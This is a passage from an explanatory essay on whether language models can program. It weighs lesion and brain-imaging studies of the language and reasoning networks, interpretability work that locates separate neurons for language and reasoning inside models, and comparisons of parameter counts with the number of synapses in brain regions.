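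More damage in the multiple demand network went with a greater loss of fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage in the language network did not (0.04). The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency, tested by asking people to list words beginning with a given letter. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. The researchers also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of severe damage to the language network. Varley and Kean's patients provide that evidence.

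Cipolotti and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which brain regions matter. They gave a 12-item puzzle test to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people averaged 8.7 correct answers, compared with 8.1 for patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, 7.7 for those with left frontal damage and 6.5 for those with right frontal damage. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, neither the presence nor the extent of damage in the multiple demand network predicted the score.

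The two studies measured the extent of damage differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Woolgar and colleagues estimated the volume of damage inside the network, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each patient's damage that lay inside it. By the second measure, a tiny injury wholly within the network counts as 100%, while a large one that destroys far more of the network may count as 40%. Only 23 of the 176 patients had no damage to the network, which left a small group for comparison. Damage to one part of the network, on the right side of the frontal lobe, did predict scores.

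Other work supports a separation between language and reasoning but doesn't settle the boundaries. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2010) studied 241 patients and linked lower general intelligence to damage in frontal and parietal areas and in the nerve fibres that join them. In stroke patients, *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* linked language problems mainly to left-sided damage and executive control problems mainly to right-sided damage. It also found mixed impairments, such as poor verbal memory, that fit neither group.

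None of these studies asked patients to read or write code, so the evidence that people need these frontal and parietal areas to program is indirect. Damage there makes it harder to solve new problems, and people who solve new problems well tend to learn to program well. That makes the first step plausible for writing programs, and the rule-finding results make it likely that some of the underlying reasoning survives the loss of grammar. An informative direct test would need people who could program before their injury and now have profound aphasia, and very few people will meet both conditions.

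### What language is for, and what understanding takes

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue more broadly from evidence of this kind that language and thought can each survive without the other, and that languages have the properties one would expect of a system for communicating. According to MIT News (2024), some features of languages help a message get through despite noise or a lapse of attention. Fedorenko argues that someone thinking silently would not need these features. She and her co-authors conclude that language reflects the sophistication of human thought but does not produce it.

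Watumull replied in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language, like art, has no purpose, that it creates thoughts rather than expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He draws on aesthetics and on Chomsky's minimalist programme in linguistics. The patients' ability to find rules after losing grammar counts against a strong version of this view. A weaker version, in which language helps people first form certain thoughts, is compatible with everything the patients could do.

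Another group of critics doubts that the brain has a separate language network, because a person following a story uses much of the cortex. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two positions by proposing that the language network builds a shallow representation of a sentence, based on how people use words, and that deeper understanding requires the brain to send this information to other systems. Those systems build models of the people, objects and places that the sentence describes. They also respond to pictures and films, so they are not language systems. Liu and Bedny similarly suggest that when people read code, the language network passes the gist of the program to the reasoning network.

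The evidence for export is strongest for reasoning about other minds. An area on the right side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds when people read about what a character believes, even if they aren't asked about it. It does not respond to a similar passage that requires an inference about a physical representation. Areas for physical reasoning respond more to verbal problems about objects than to verbal problems about people. There is only preliminary evidence that descriptions of places engage the areas for navigation, and researchers disagree about when action words such as "kick" engage motor areas.

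Casto and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence covers very few systems. They also say that researchers have no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply someone has understood a text, which makes their proposal hard to disprove. Most of their evidence comes from brain scans, which, like the scans of programmers, show that a system is active during a task but not that the task requires it.

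If the proposal is right, premise 3 is more demanding, because a programmer who reads "the page freezes when someone logs in twice" needs a model of the situation as well as the meaning of the words. But the proposal doesn't cover what a machine would need to build such a model. Casto and colleagues leave open whether artificial systems need separate modules for deep understanding.

### Calculators, chess engines and compilers

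Even if people need certain brain areas to program, a machine might program without anything similar. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Hilary Putnam used the idea in the 1960s to argue that pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus might feel pain with a very different brain.

Arithmetic engages the multiple demand network in people, but it can be done without that network. Adding 47 and 38 requires carrying the 1, and without the carry the result would be 75 instead of 85. A person has to remember the 1. A calculator has no multiple demand network and carries the 1 as an electrical signal that passes from one circuit to the next.

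A chess engine shows that people may need some functions only because of their own limits. Human players can follow only a few lines of play, so they rely on experience to pick which moves to consider. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it could be much less selective. Both humans and Deep Blue still had to keep track of the position and compare the consequences of different moves.

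The same caution applies to some of what the multiple demand network does. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people make more mistakes when their instructions contain more rules, even if they know that some of the rules don't currently apply. People have to work to focus on the relevant rule, whereas an ordinary computer program can store rules that don't apply without any interference.

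The closest comparison for programming is a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. It breaks the code into its grammatical parts, keeps a table of the names in use and rejects code that violates the language's rules. Ivanova and colleagues infer that the multiple demand network stores people's knowledge of a programming language's syntax. Compilers apply the same syntax more reliably than people, using rules that their designers wrote down. But a compiler cannot work out what a program should do, or detect that a valid program solves the wrong problem.

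These examples refute the claim that a machine needs the brain's anatomy, but they don't show that a language model can program. People designed the carry circuit, the chess search and the compiler's grammar for one purpose each. A neural network trained on text would have to learn such functions from its training, and premise 4 addresses whether it will.

A defender of premise 3 could also argue that the task forces a system to keep language and logic apart. Kean and colleagues suggest that natural language is too vague and ambiguous for formal inference. They cite work in which language models did much better on reasoning problems after translating them into formal logic and handing them to a theorem-proving program. They leave open whether the separation is inevitable or an accident of evolution. Even if it is inevitable, the task requires only an unambiguous format for reasoning. A compiler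 also has such a format, since it turns code into a tree structure before translating it.

### What programming requires

Premise 3 survives as a claim about functions. Whatever carries them out, a system that programs as well as a professional has to be able to do the following:

- Hold and update values, such as a running total that changes on each pass of a loop.
- Apply rules exactly, so that renaming a variable consistently does not change the answer.
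- Infer a rule from examples, as when a programmer works out which inputs make a program fail.
- Choose subgoals, such as reproducing a fault before trying to repair it.
- Check results against what the program should do, and revise the code when they differ.
- Model the situation, including what the users want and what the authors of the existing code assumed.

These requirements come from the task itself rather than from brain scans, and a particular problem may not need all of them. For example, someone who knows the formula can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 without keeping a running total. But no such shortcut works for programs in general, so a system that lacks one of these functions will fail on some problems that a professional can solve.

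The functions also do not all have to be inside one brain or one network. Varley's patients wrote down the intermediate steps of their calculations, and professional programmers have the computer run their tests. A language model can store a value in the text it writes. The requirement therefore applies to the whole system, including its notes and tools.

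## Whether a language model corresponds only to the language network

According to premise 2, a language model supplies only what the language network supplies. The idea grew out of the finding that when a model processes the sentences or stories that people read or heard in a scanner, its internal activity predicts a good part of the activity in their language networks. Schrimpf and colleagues reported this match in 2021, and several other groups have since found it too. The method behind the match cannot show that a model has nothing corresponding to the rest of the brain, although the match may make the model look like an artificial copy of the language network alone. Researchers have since looked inside models more directly.

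### How researchers compute brain alignment

A model consists of layers, each containing thousands of units. For every token, each unit outputs a number, its activation. To compute brain alignment, researchers record people's brain responses to a set of sentences and collect the model's activations for the same sentences. They then fit a regression, which finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the brain responses, and test it on sentences left out of the fitting. The raw score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and recorded responses.

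Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore estimated how well other people's recordings predict those of a given person. They divided the raw score by this figure, $c$:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{r}{c}.$$

A score of 1 means the model predicts a person's brain responses about as well as other people's brain responses do. In most of the datasets, $c$ was between 0.09 and 0.22, so even a small correlation could produce a high score.

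The score also depends on how researchers split and choose the data. If sentences from one passage appear in both the fitting and test data, the regression can use their shared topic, and holding out whole topics halved the raw score. At the end of its training, a small model called SmolLM2-360M averaged 0.54 over five datasets, but it scored 1.05 on a dataset of short written passages and 0.05 on one of spoken stories.

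Even untrained models with random parameters reached about half the alignment of trained models. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced this to how a model's design combines information from successive words. Part of the match therefore comes from the design and reveals little about the skills a model has learned.

### Why a match with one network does not rule out others

A regression uses the activations that help predict the brain signal and ignores the rest. A weather station's readings may predict the temperature in a nearby garden very well, but this doesn't show that the station measures only temperature. AlKhamissi and colleagues also restricted the comparison in advance to units that distinguish sentences from made-up words, so a model's other units could not affect the score.

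Computing the same score for the multiple demand network would help, but suitable recordings are scarce. The passages in public datasets do not reliably engage that network, so responses vary too much from person to person. Experiments that engage it usually yield one average response to a block of hard problems, not a response to each problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect models with greater functional competence to align better with this network, but they left the test for future work. The lack of a known match is therefore not evidence that models lack the network's functions.

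### What keeps improving after the match levels off

If a model were only an artificial language network, its other abilities should stop improving when its match with the brain's language network does. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They examined 34 checkpoints for each of eight models, which ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and had all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

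For the first 128 million tokens, alignment stayed close to that of an untrained model. It then rose steeply, peaked at about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and levelled off. Scores on two large grammar tests followed a similar course. Scores on six tests of world knowledge and of social, physical and commonsense reasoning began to rise later and were still rising after alignment had levelled off. Across the checkpoints, formal competence tracked alignment significantly more closely than functional competence did.

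Larger models did not match the brain better. When the researchers took the same number of units from each model, average alignment fell between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models also became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to models becoming better than people at predicting text. The magazine Foom nevertheless took the work as support for viewing commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". AlKhamissi told Foom that models' similarity to the brain is "probably" still increasing, but that researchers are not completely sure.

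These results count against the word "only" in premise 2, because the models gained abilities that their match with the language network did not reflect. The results do not identify those abilities. In each test the model picks the most probable of several answers, and it can improve at this by storing more facts, without getting better at following a loop. The gain was also small in SmolLM2-360M, whose average functional score rose only from 0.52 to 0.57 between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, with a dip in between.

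### Localizers and ablation in models

A more direct test is to find the units that a model uses for language, switch them off and see what it can still do. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in 18 models. They used the localizer for the human language network, comparing the size of each unit's activations for sentences and for lists of made-up words, and selected the units with the most reliable differences, as measured by a t-value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies this procedure to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selects the top 1% of units.

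Ablation resembles a stroke, except that researchers choose what to damage. Losing any units may do some harm, so ablation needs a control, commonly ablating the same number of randomly chosen units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second control, ablating the units least active during the task. In *The LLM Language Network*, ablating the language units impaired language performance more than ablating the same number of other units.

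The same approach gave less clear results for reasoning. EPFL's announcement of the work, *New preprint* (2025), claimed that the team had found units mirroring the language network, the multiple demand network and the network for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe and want. But *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for reasoning as mixed.

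Later work on theory of mind was more encouraging. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes ablating theory-of-mind units in 20 models and, as a control, the least active units. The theory-of-mind units were generally involved in pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. The researchers conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics share units that affect the models' behaviour.

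In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle object to the method behind *The LLM Language Network*. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so setting a unit to zero puts the model into a state it rarely enters in normal use, and its performance may fall even if the unit has no role in the task. The localizer may worsen this problem because it searches for large differences in activation. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so the search is likely to pick them, and disturbing them severely harms the model's performance in general. On this account, *The LLM Language Network* may have ablated outliers rather than a language network.

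Ablation can show that a model needs certain units for a task, but even with better controls, it cannot show that those units are enough to perform it.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

To close this gap, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough for a task, so that the model still performs the task when researchers corrupt everything else. They corrupt a connection by replacing its signal with the one from a slightly different input. "The keys on the cabinet", for example, calls for the verb "are", while "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". If the circuit for agreement is complete, a model that receives the plural sentence through the circuit and the singular one through all its other connections should still choose "are". The researchers measured this with a quantity called faithfulness,

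$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\varnothing$ its score when every connection is corrupt, and $m_C$ its score when only the circuit is intact. For each task they kept the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

They compared five formal tasks, such as verb agreement, with five functional ones, such as remembering which box contains an apple. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits were small. Verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and recalling the colour of an object on a table needed 3.00%.

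If a model had a single grammar network, its formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Different kinds of grammar therefore used largely different connections, as grammar and reasoning did.

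Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when the researchers tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type. A few shared connections may account for much of the circuits' performance, which would explain how circuits that overlap so little can partly perform each other's tasks. The study cannot settle premise 2 for programming, though, because the researchers grouped reasoning and factual knowledge into one category and did not test code.

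### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, separated the kinds of reasoning. Their 46 tasks covered four domains, each corresponding to a brain network: language (eight tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (nine) and social reasoning (nine). Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and simple algorithms such as sorting numbers. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions.

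The method, attribution patching, starts from pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. In one pair, the original Python function multiplies its input by 4 and then adds 3, so an input of 4 gives 19. In the alternative version, the second step multiplies by 3, so the same input gives 48. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model got both answers right. For each neuron $i$, they then computed the score

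$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}.$$

The two $z$ terms are the neuron's activations for the two versions of the problem. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to adding 3 and multiplying by 3 and also influences the answer. Otherwise, either the difference between the activations or the gradient is zero, which makes the score zero.

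The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and took the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured overlap as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle did, but with neurons instead of connections. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and all six models showed the pattern. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so the domains are distinct but far from completely separate.

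The scores only estimate each neuron's influence, so the researchers also tested it directly. They took the top-scoring neurons for one task, gave the model a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they would have had for the alternative version of the new problem. Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

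| Domain whose neurons the researchers altered | Neuron overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points (difference not significant) |

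The results for the language neurons matter most for premise 2. Altering these neurons hardly affected reasoning, and altering the neurons for the other domains lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. This is a double dissociation like the one in people with brain damage. For example, asked how heat ages a rubber band, one model gave the right physical explanation in faulty English when its language neurons were off, and a wrong explanation in good English when its physical-reasoning neurons were off.

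In the models, as in the brain, code grouped with arithmetic and logic rather than language. Han and colleagues had put these tasks in one domain themselves, but they also ran a clustering program that grouped tasks only by shared neurons. Its four groups closely matched their four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Code and arithmetic may share some neurons because several of the Python tasks involve sums, though others only require picking an item from a list or choosing between two words.

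### The same test on GPT-2

The grouping might have come from the wording of the tasks, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. It got both answers right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal pairs, 5% of the physical ones and 9% of the social ones. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the other three types because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

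GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Since GPT-2 can represent the difference between words about people and words about objects, the divisions in the larger models probably depend on more than vocabulary. The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures of similarity. The best measure, based on the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, about half the score for neurons.

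Premise 2 is therefore a fair description of GPT-2, at least on these tasks. This fits Fedorenko's remark that the language network resembles "early LLMs". But GPT-2 differs from the other six models in size, training data and instruction tuning. The comparison cannot show which of these differences produced the divisions, or whether the divisions help a model reason.

Han and colleagues suggest that the divisions prevent interference, though they did not test this. Predicting a single word in a detective novel can require grammar, deduction, guesses about motives and knowledge of how bullets travel. If the same neurons handled everything, different kinds of information could interfere with one another, and learning in one domain could overwrite what the model had learned in another. The theory that brains separate functions to save energy can't explain the divisions in the models, because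 nothing in their training penalises active neurons.

### How much the separate neurons prove

The degree of separation depends on how many neurons researchers count. When Han and colleagues widened the selection from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. A wider selection includes more neurons that many kinds of task share. This may help explain why Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, whose circuits contained a larger share of each model, found less separation. They also used smaller models and counted connections instead of neurons.

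The loss of 25.9 points overstates how much the models depend on these neurons, because replacing an activation with its value from the alternative problem both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, this replacement lowered scores on the formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points. Replacing the same activations with their averages lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by 6.2. The difference between domains remained with all three methods, but the model could solve most of the problems without these neurons' normal contribution.

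The tasks are also much simpler than programming, and the Python functions are a few lines long. The method examines neurons only at the last token before the answer, so it could not follow a model through the steps of a long solution, such as finding a fault, changing the code and checking the result.

The comparison with the brain is less exact than the matching names suggest. Many of the 46 tasks have never been run in a brain scanner, and Han and colleagues assigned some of them to a domain based on a network's general description, which risks misplacing them. For example, they placed syllogisms with the multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms did not increase its response. If that is right, a model that solves syllogisms with the same neurons it uses for arithmetic differs from the brain in this respect.

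Separation also doesn't show how a model computes. The neurons for arithmetic could be separate from those for grammar whether they carry out a general procedure or store many remembered patterns.

Han and colleagues attribute the divisions to next-token prediction, but all six models had also undergone instruction tuning, which may have contributed. They cite evidence that such tuning leaves a model's circuits largely intact, and Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found partial separation in models without it. The possible effect of instruction tuning matters more for premise 4, about what more text can teach, than for premise 2.

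For models like these six, premise 2 is false as stated. They can predict the output of short programs using neurons that contribute little to the language tasks. Someone defending the four-premise argument could reply that these functions are too weak for professional programming. That may be true, but they would then be accepting that the functions exist, and the argument would depend on how well the functions work and whether more training improves them.

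### Expert models and built-in modules

Another way to test premise 2 is to see whether a model's activity can predict activity in brain areas outside the language network. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned each of three text-trained models into six "experts", one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made one set by instructing the model to focus on a subject and another by training it further on text about that subject. They then tested how well each expert predicted brain activity in 62 people listening to stories or reading short passages.

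For each brain region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. If expertise made no difference, the expert whose subject matched the region would have an average rank of 3.5. The matching experts did better than this in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly better in 12. The best average rank was 1.9, for an instructed Llama model and three listeners.

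Instructions worked about as well as further training, although they don't change a model's parameters. Sourati and colleagues infer that a model trained only on text already represents these subjects in a way that resembles the brain's division of labour. Expertise in something irrelevant, such as restoring vintage typewriters, did not have the same effect.

The effect is very small. Pooled over all 62 people, the matching experts ranked only 0.2 to 0.5 places better than chance, and the correlation between their predictions and brain activity was only about 0.001 higher than for the other experts. In two of nine comparisons, a list of words about the subject did at least as well as an instruction to be an expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the passages in one of the three datasets do not reliably engage the multiple demand network. People listening to a story are also not solving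 problems, so the match may reflect what the text is about rather than an ability to reason about it. None of the experts specialised in code.

Developers can also build brain-like divisions into a model, as Mahowald and colleagues had suggested. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues divided the layers of an ordinary pretrained language model into four expert modules and trained the modules to specialise in brain-like ways. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved reasoning performance and made the models easier to interpret and steer. The result does not show that models need built-in modules to reason, because Han and colleagues describe performance as preserved rather than improved.

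## Comparing model size with the size of brain regions

One argument uses a comparison of sizes to conclude that a language model's reasoning must be too weak for professional programming. If a model about as large as the brain's language areas matches people at language, matching them at reasoning should take additional parameters in proportion to the size of the brain's reasoning areas. Unlike the four-premise argument, this one uses numbers that researchers can check.

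### Millidge's estimate

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, made an estimate of this kind in 2022. He treated each synapse, a connection through which one neuron influences another, as equivalent to one parameter in a model. He assumed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 16 billion neurons with about 1,000 synapses each:

$$16 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 16 \times 10^{12}.$$

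This gives the cortex 16 trillion "parameters", about 90 times as many as GPT-3.

Millidge estimated the share of the cortex used for language from Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two regions traditionally associated with it. A classic anatomical map divides the cortex into roughly 50 Brodmann areas. Broca's and Wernicke's areas cover three of these, so he put their share at 6%. He estimated that they contain 400 to 700 million neurons, which he converted to 400 to 700 billion parameters. The largest language models of the time were close to this size. PaLM had about 540 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion. Millidge concluded that language models were within a factor of ten or so of the human level.

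The arithmetic does not quite work, because 6% of 16 billion neurons is 960 million, which gives nearly 1 trillion parameters. His range corresponds to 2.5% to 4.4% of the cortex. Counting the language areas only on the left side of the brain would halve the figure to 480 billion, which is within his range, but he does not mention this adjustment. The error is small compared with the uncertainty he expected in his figures, which was up to a factor of ten and perhaps a hundred, but an estimate that uncertain would have "matched" models of very different sizes.

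The choice of areas is also doubtful, because localizers find the language network in a different set of patches. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* describes this part of the cortex as several networks running side by side through multiple lobes, so a Brodmann area may contain parts of more than one network.

Millidge noticed that the models of 2022 were much better than people at some language tasks and much worse at others, usually those involving abstract logic or long-term consistency. He suggested that these abilities depend on other brain regions, on grounding (the connection between words and the physical world), or on both. A model might learn from text to do what another brain region does, but if these abilities require grounding, text alone may never be enough. We can't determine which explanation is right by comparing sizes.

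### Extending the sum to programming

To apply Millidge's method to programming, we need to know what share of the cortex the multiple demand network takes up. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) mapped the network in 449 people using tests of working memory, arithmetic, and reasoning about shapes and textures. The map divides each side of the cortex into 180 areas. Ten formed a core that responded most strongly to the tests, and another 17 surrounded it.

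If every area had the same number of neurons, the core would make up 5.6% of the cortex and the full network 15%. The last two rows of the table use these shares as an illustration, and neither Assem and colleagues nor Millidge made this calculation. The other rows give Millidge's own figures.

| Brain region | Share of cortex | Implied parameters | Model Millidge used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
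| Language areas | 6% | 400–700 billion (960 billion if calculated correctly) | PaLM, 540 billion |
| Visual areas | About 30% | 3–5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, 0.9 billion |
| Auditory areas | About 7% | 0.7–1 trillion | Whisper, 1.2 billion |
| Multiple demand core (illustration) | 5.6% | 0.9 trillion | – |
| Full multiple demand network (illustration) | 15% | 2.4 trillion | – |

If programming uses both the language areas and the multiple demand network, their combined size is equivalent to 1.3 to 3.4 trillion parameters. A model with far fewer than a trillion parameters should then be unable to program like a person, however well its developers train it.

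Some current models meet this requirement. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as the illustrative figure for the full network. This match is at least as close as the one between PaLM and the language areas, but it is a coincidence. Counting only the core would have given less than half that figure. The sum also leaves out the caudate and the cerebellum, which are outside the cortex and where Assem and colleagues found activity during the same tasks.

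The inputs are uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that estimate an average of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that even the standard figure for the whole brain lacks a proper justification and that the true number could be from 61 to 99 billion. Millidge chose 1,000 synapses per neuron, the low end of a range that reaches 10,000. The multiple demand network corresponds to about 0.6 trillion parameters with the lowest of these inputs and about 32 trillion with the highest, so the comparison puts little constraint on how large a model needs to be.

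### Vision and speech models

The method does badly on the other two skills Millidge applied it to. Stable Diffusion generates near-photorealistic images from written descriptions, yet the estimate for the visual areas is several thousand times its size. Whisper transcribes speech almost as accurately as people do, but the estimate for the auditory areas is several hundred times its size. In a 2023 follow-up, Millidge called this mismatch a potential problem for his view and listed possible explanations.

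One explanation was that the comparison is unfair, because drawing a picture is a different task from seeing, and the visual areas also have to combine the input from two moving eyes and follow a changing scene. Millidge thought that handling video might take models 10 to 100 times larger. That explanation is weaker now, because Qwen3.8-27B, a single model with 27 billion parameters, processes text, images and videos up to an hour long, according to Qwen's August 2026 model card. Its parameter count is less than a hundredth of the estimate for the visual areas alone, although the model card does not compare the model with people.

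Another explanation was that a computer can use the same parameters repeatedly. Some image models apply one small edge-detecting filter to every part of the picture. The brain cannot move a filter around, so it needs separate neurons and synapses to detect edges at each location. Stable Diffusion also reuses its parameters by running the same network many times to turn random noise into a picture. In both cases, the number of parameters understates how much computation the model does.

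Synapses differ from parameters in other ways, as Millidge acknowledged. A synapse is noisy, so it may store less information than a parameter. But some synapses can change both quickly and slowly, while an ordinary parameter stays fixed when a model is running. A neuron's branches may also combine signals in more complicated ways than the weighted sums in a model. Noise would lower the number of parameters equivalent to one synapse and the other differences would raise it, but nobody knows the net effect.

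### Smaller models that outperform larger ones

The method seemed to work only for language, until smaller models improved. In *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models* (2024), Millidge wrote that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer now clearly outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion. He concluded that developers had been "exceptionally bad" at training small language models. The main mistake was giving models too little text for their size. PaLM's similarity in size to the language areas therefore reflected how developers trained models in 2022, rather than how many parameters language requires.

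Programming shows the same pattern. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reported that a new model with 27 billion parameters outscored the company's previous open flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion. The smaller model scored 53.5 against 50.9 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line.

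These are the developer's own results, and the difference in size depends on which parameters are counted. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only some of its parameters. It uses 17 billion parameters per token, while the newer, smaller model uses all 27 billion of its parameters, so the newer model is larger by that measure. Anyone comparing models with brain regions would have to decide whether to match synapses to total parameters or to parameters used per token, and there is no obvious basis in the brain for choosing.

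Comparing two models of the same size avoids this problem. Qwen released Qwen3.8-27B about four months after Qwen3.6-27B, with the same number of parameters. Qwen reports that scores rose from 53.5 to 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro and from 13.3 to 42.2 on DeepSWE 1.1, another software engineering test. These gains show that programming performance can change a great deal while size stays fixed. Both models also process images, so their scores are weak evidence of what text alone can teach.

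Millidge has since helped to build a much smaller model trained for reasoning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, by Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 8.4 billion parameters and uses 0.76 billion of them per token. They report that it matches or exceeds DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model from 2025, on several difficult mathematics and coding tests. They expect it to do worse on tasks that require many rounds of tool use, because its reinforcement learning did not include a stage for them. Good results on self-contained problems therefore don't establish that a model this small could do a programmer's job.

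In the 2024 addendum, Millidge suggested that the brain is "deeply inefficient" in its use of parameters, at least for the senses. Although the sizes of brain regions had turned out to be a poor guide, he still thought that models largely lacked specialised systems for what episodic memory and the prefrontal cortex do. He believed this was why people were still far ahead at long-term planning, pursuing goals coherently and learning continually from experience. But researchers have since found partly separate neurons for reasoning in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, well below the size given by the brain-based estimate.

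### How much people and models read

Comparing sizes also ignores how much data each system learns from. Millidge calculated that a person who read 250 words a minute for 80 years, without stopping to eat or sleep, would read about 10 billion words. ZAYA1-8B trained on nearly 14 trillion tokens before its reinforcement learning began. A token is often shorter than a word, but the model still processed roughly a thousand times as much text.

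Image models are much closer to people in how much data they learn from. Millidge estimated in 2023 that someone who takes in ten images a second for 18 hours a day sees about 230 million a year. At that rate, a person would see 2 billion images, the size of Stable Diffusion's training set, in less than ten years. But successive views of the same room are highly repetitive, so a person's images contain less variety than the same number of unrelated images would.

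By Millidge's figures, the brain's language areas have roughly 40 to 70 synapses for every word a person could read in a lifetime, whereas ZAYA1-8B was trained on more than 1,600 tokens of text per parameter. The small models that overtook GPT-3 showed that extra text can make up for fewer parameters. We therefore cannot use the number of synapses people need with little text to work out how many parameters a model needs with far more.

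Millidge considered two reasons why people can learn from so little data. The brain may compensate for scarce data with a very large number of synapses, or it may learn more from each example. He thought the second more likely, partly because people can seek out the experiences they need, while a model receives its text in random order. If he is right, current models learn inefficiently, but that does not imply a limit on what they can eventually learn.

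The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In the stage after its initial 12 trillion tokens, ZAYA1-8B trained on a mixture that was 86% long worked solutions. Washbourne and colleagues describe such solutions as coming from strong "teacher" models. A small model may therefore be able to hold a skill that it could not have learned from ordinary human writing. Its size shows how little space is needed to hold the skill, but discovering the skill may take much more.

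### What a parameter count can bound

Parameter counts do limit how many facts a model can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains the limit using earlier findings that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. If the facts contain $I$ bits of information and each parameter can store $b$ bits, the number of parameters $N$ must satisfy

$$N \geq \frac{I}{b}.$$

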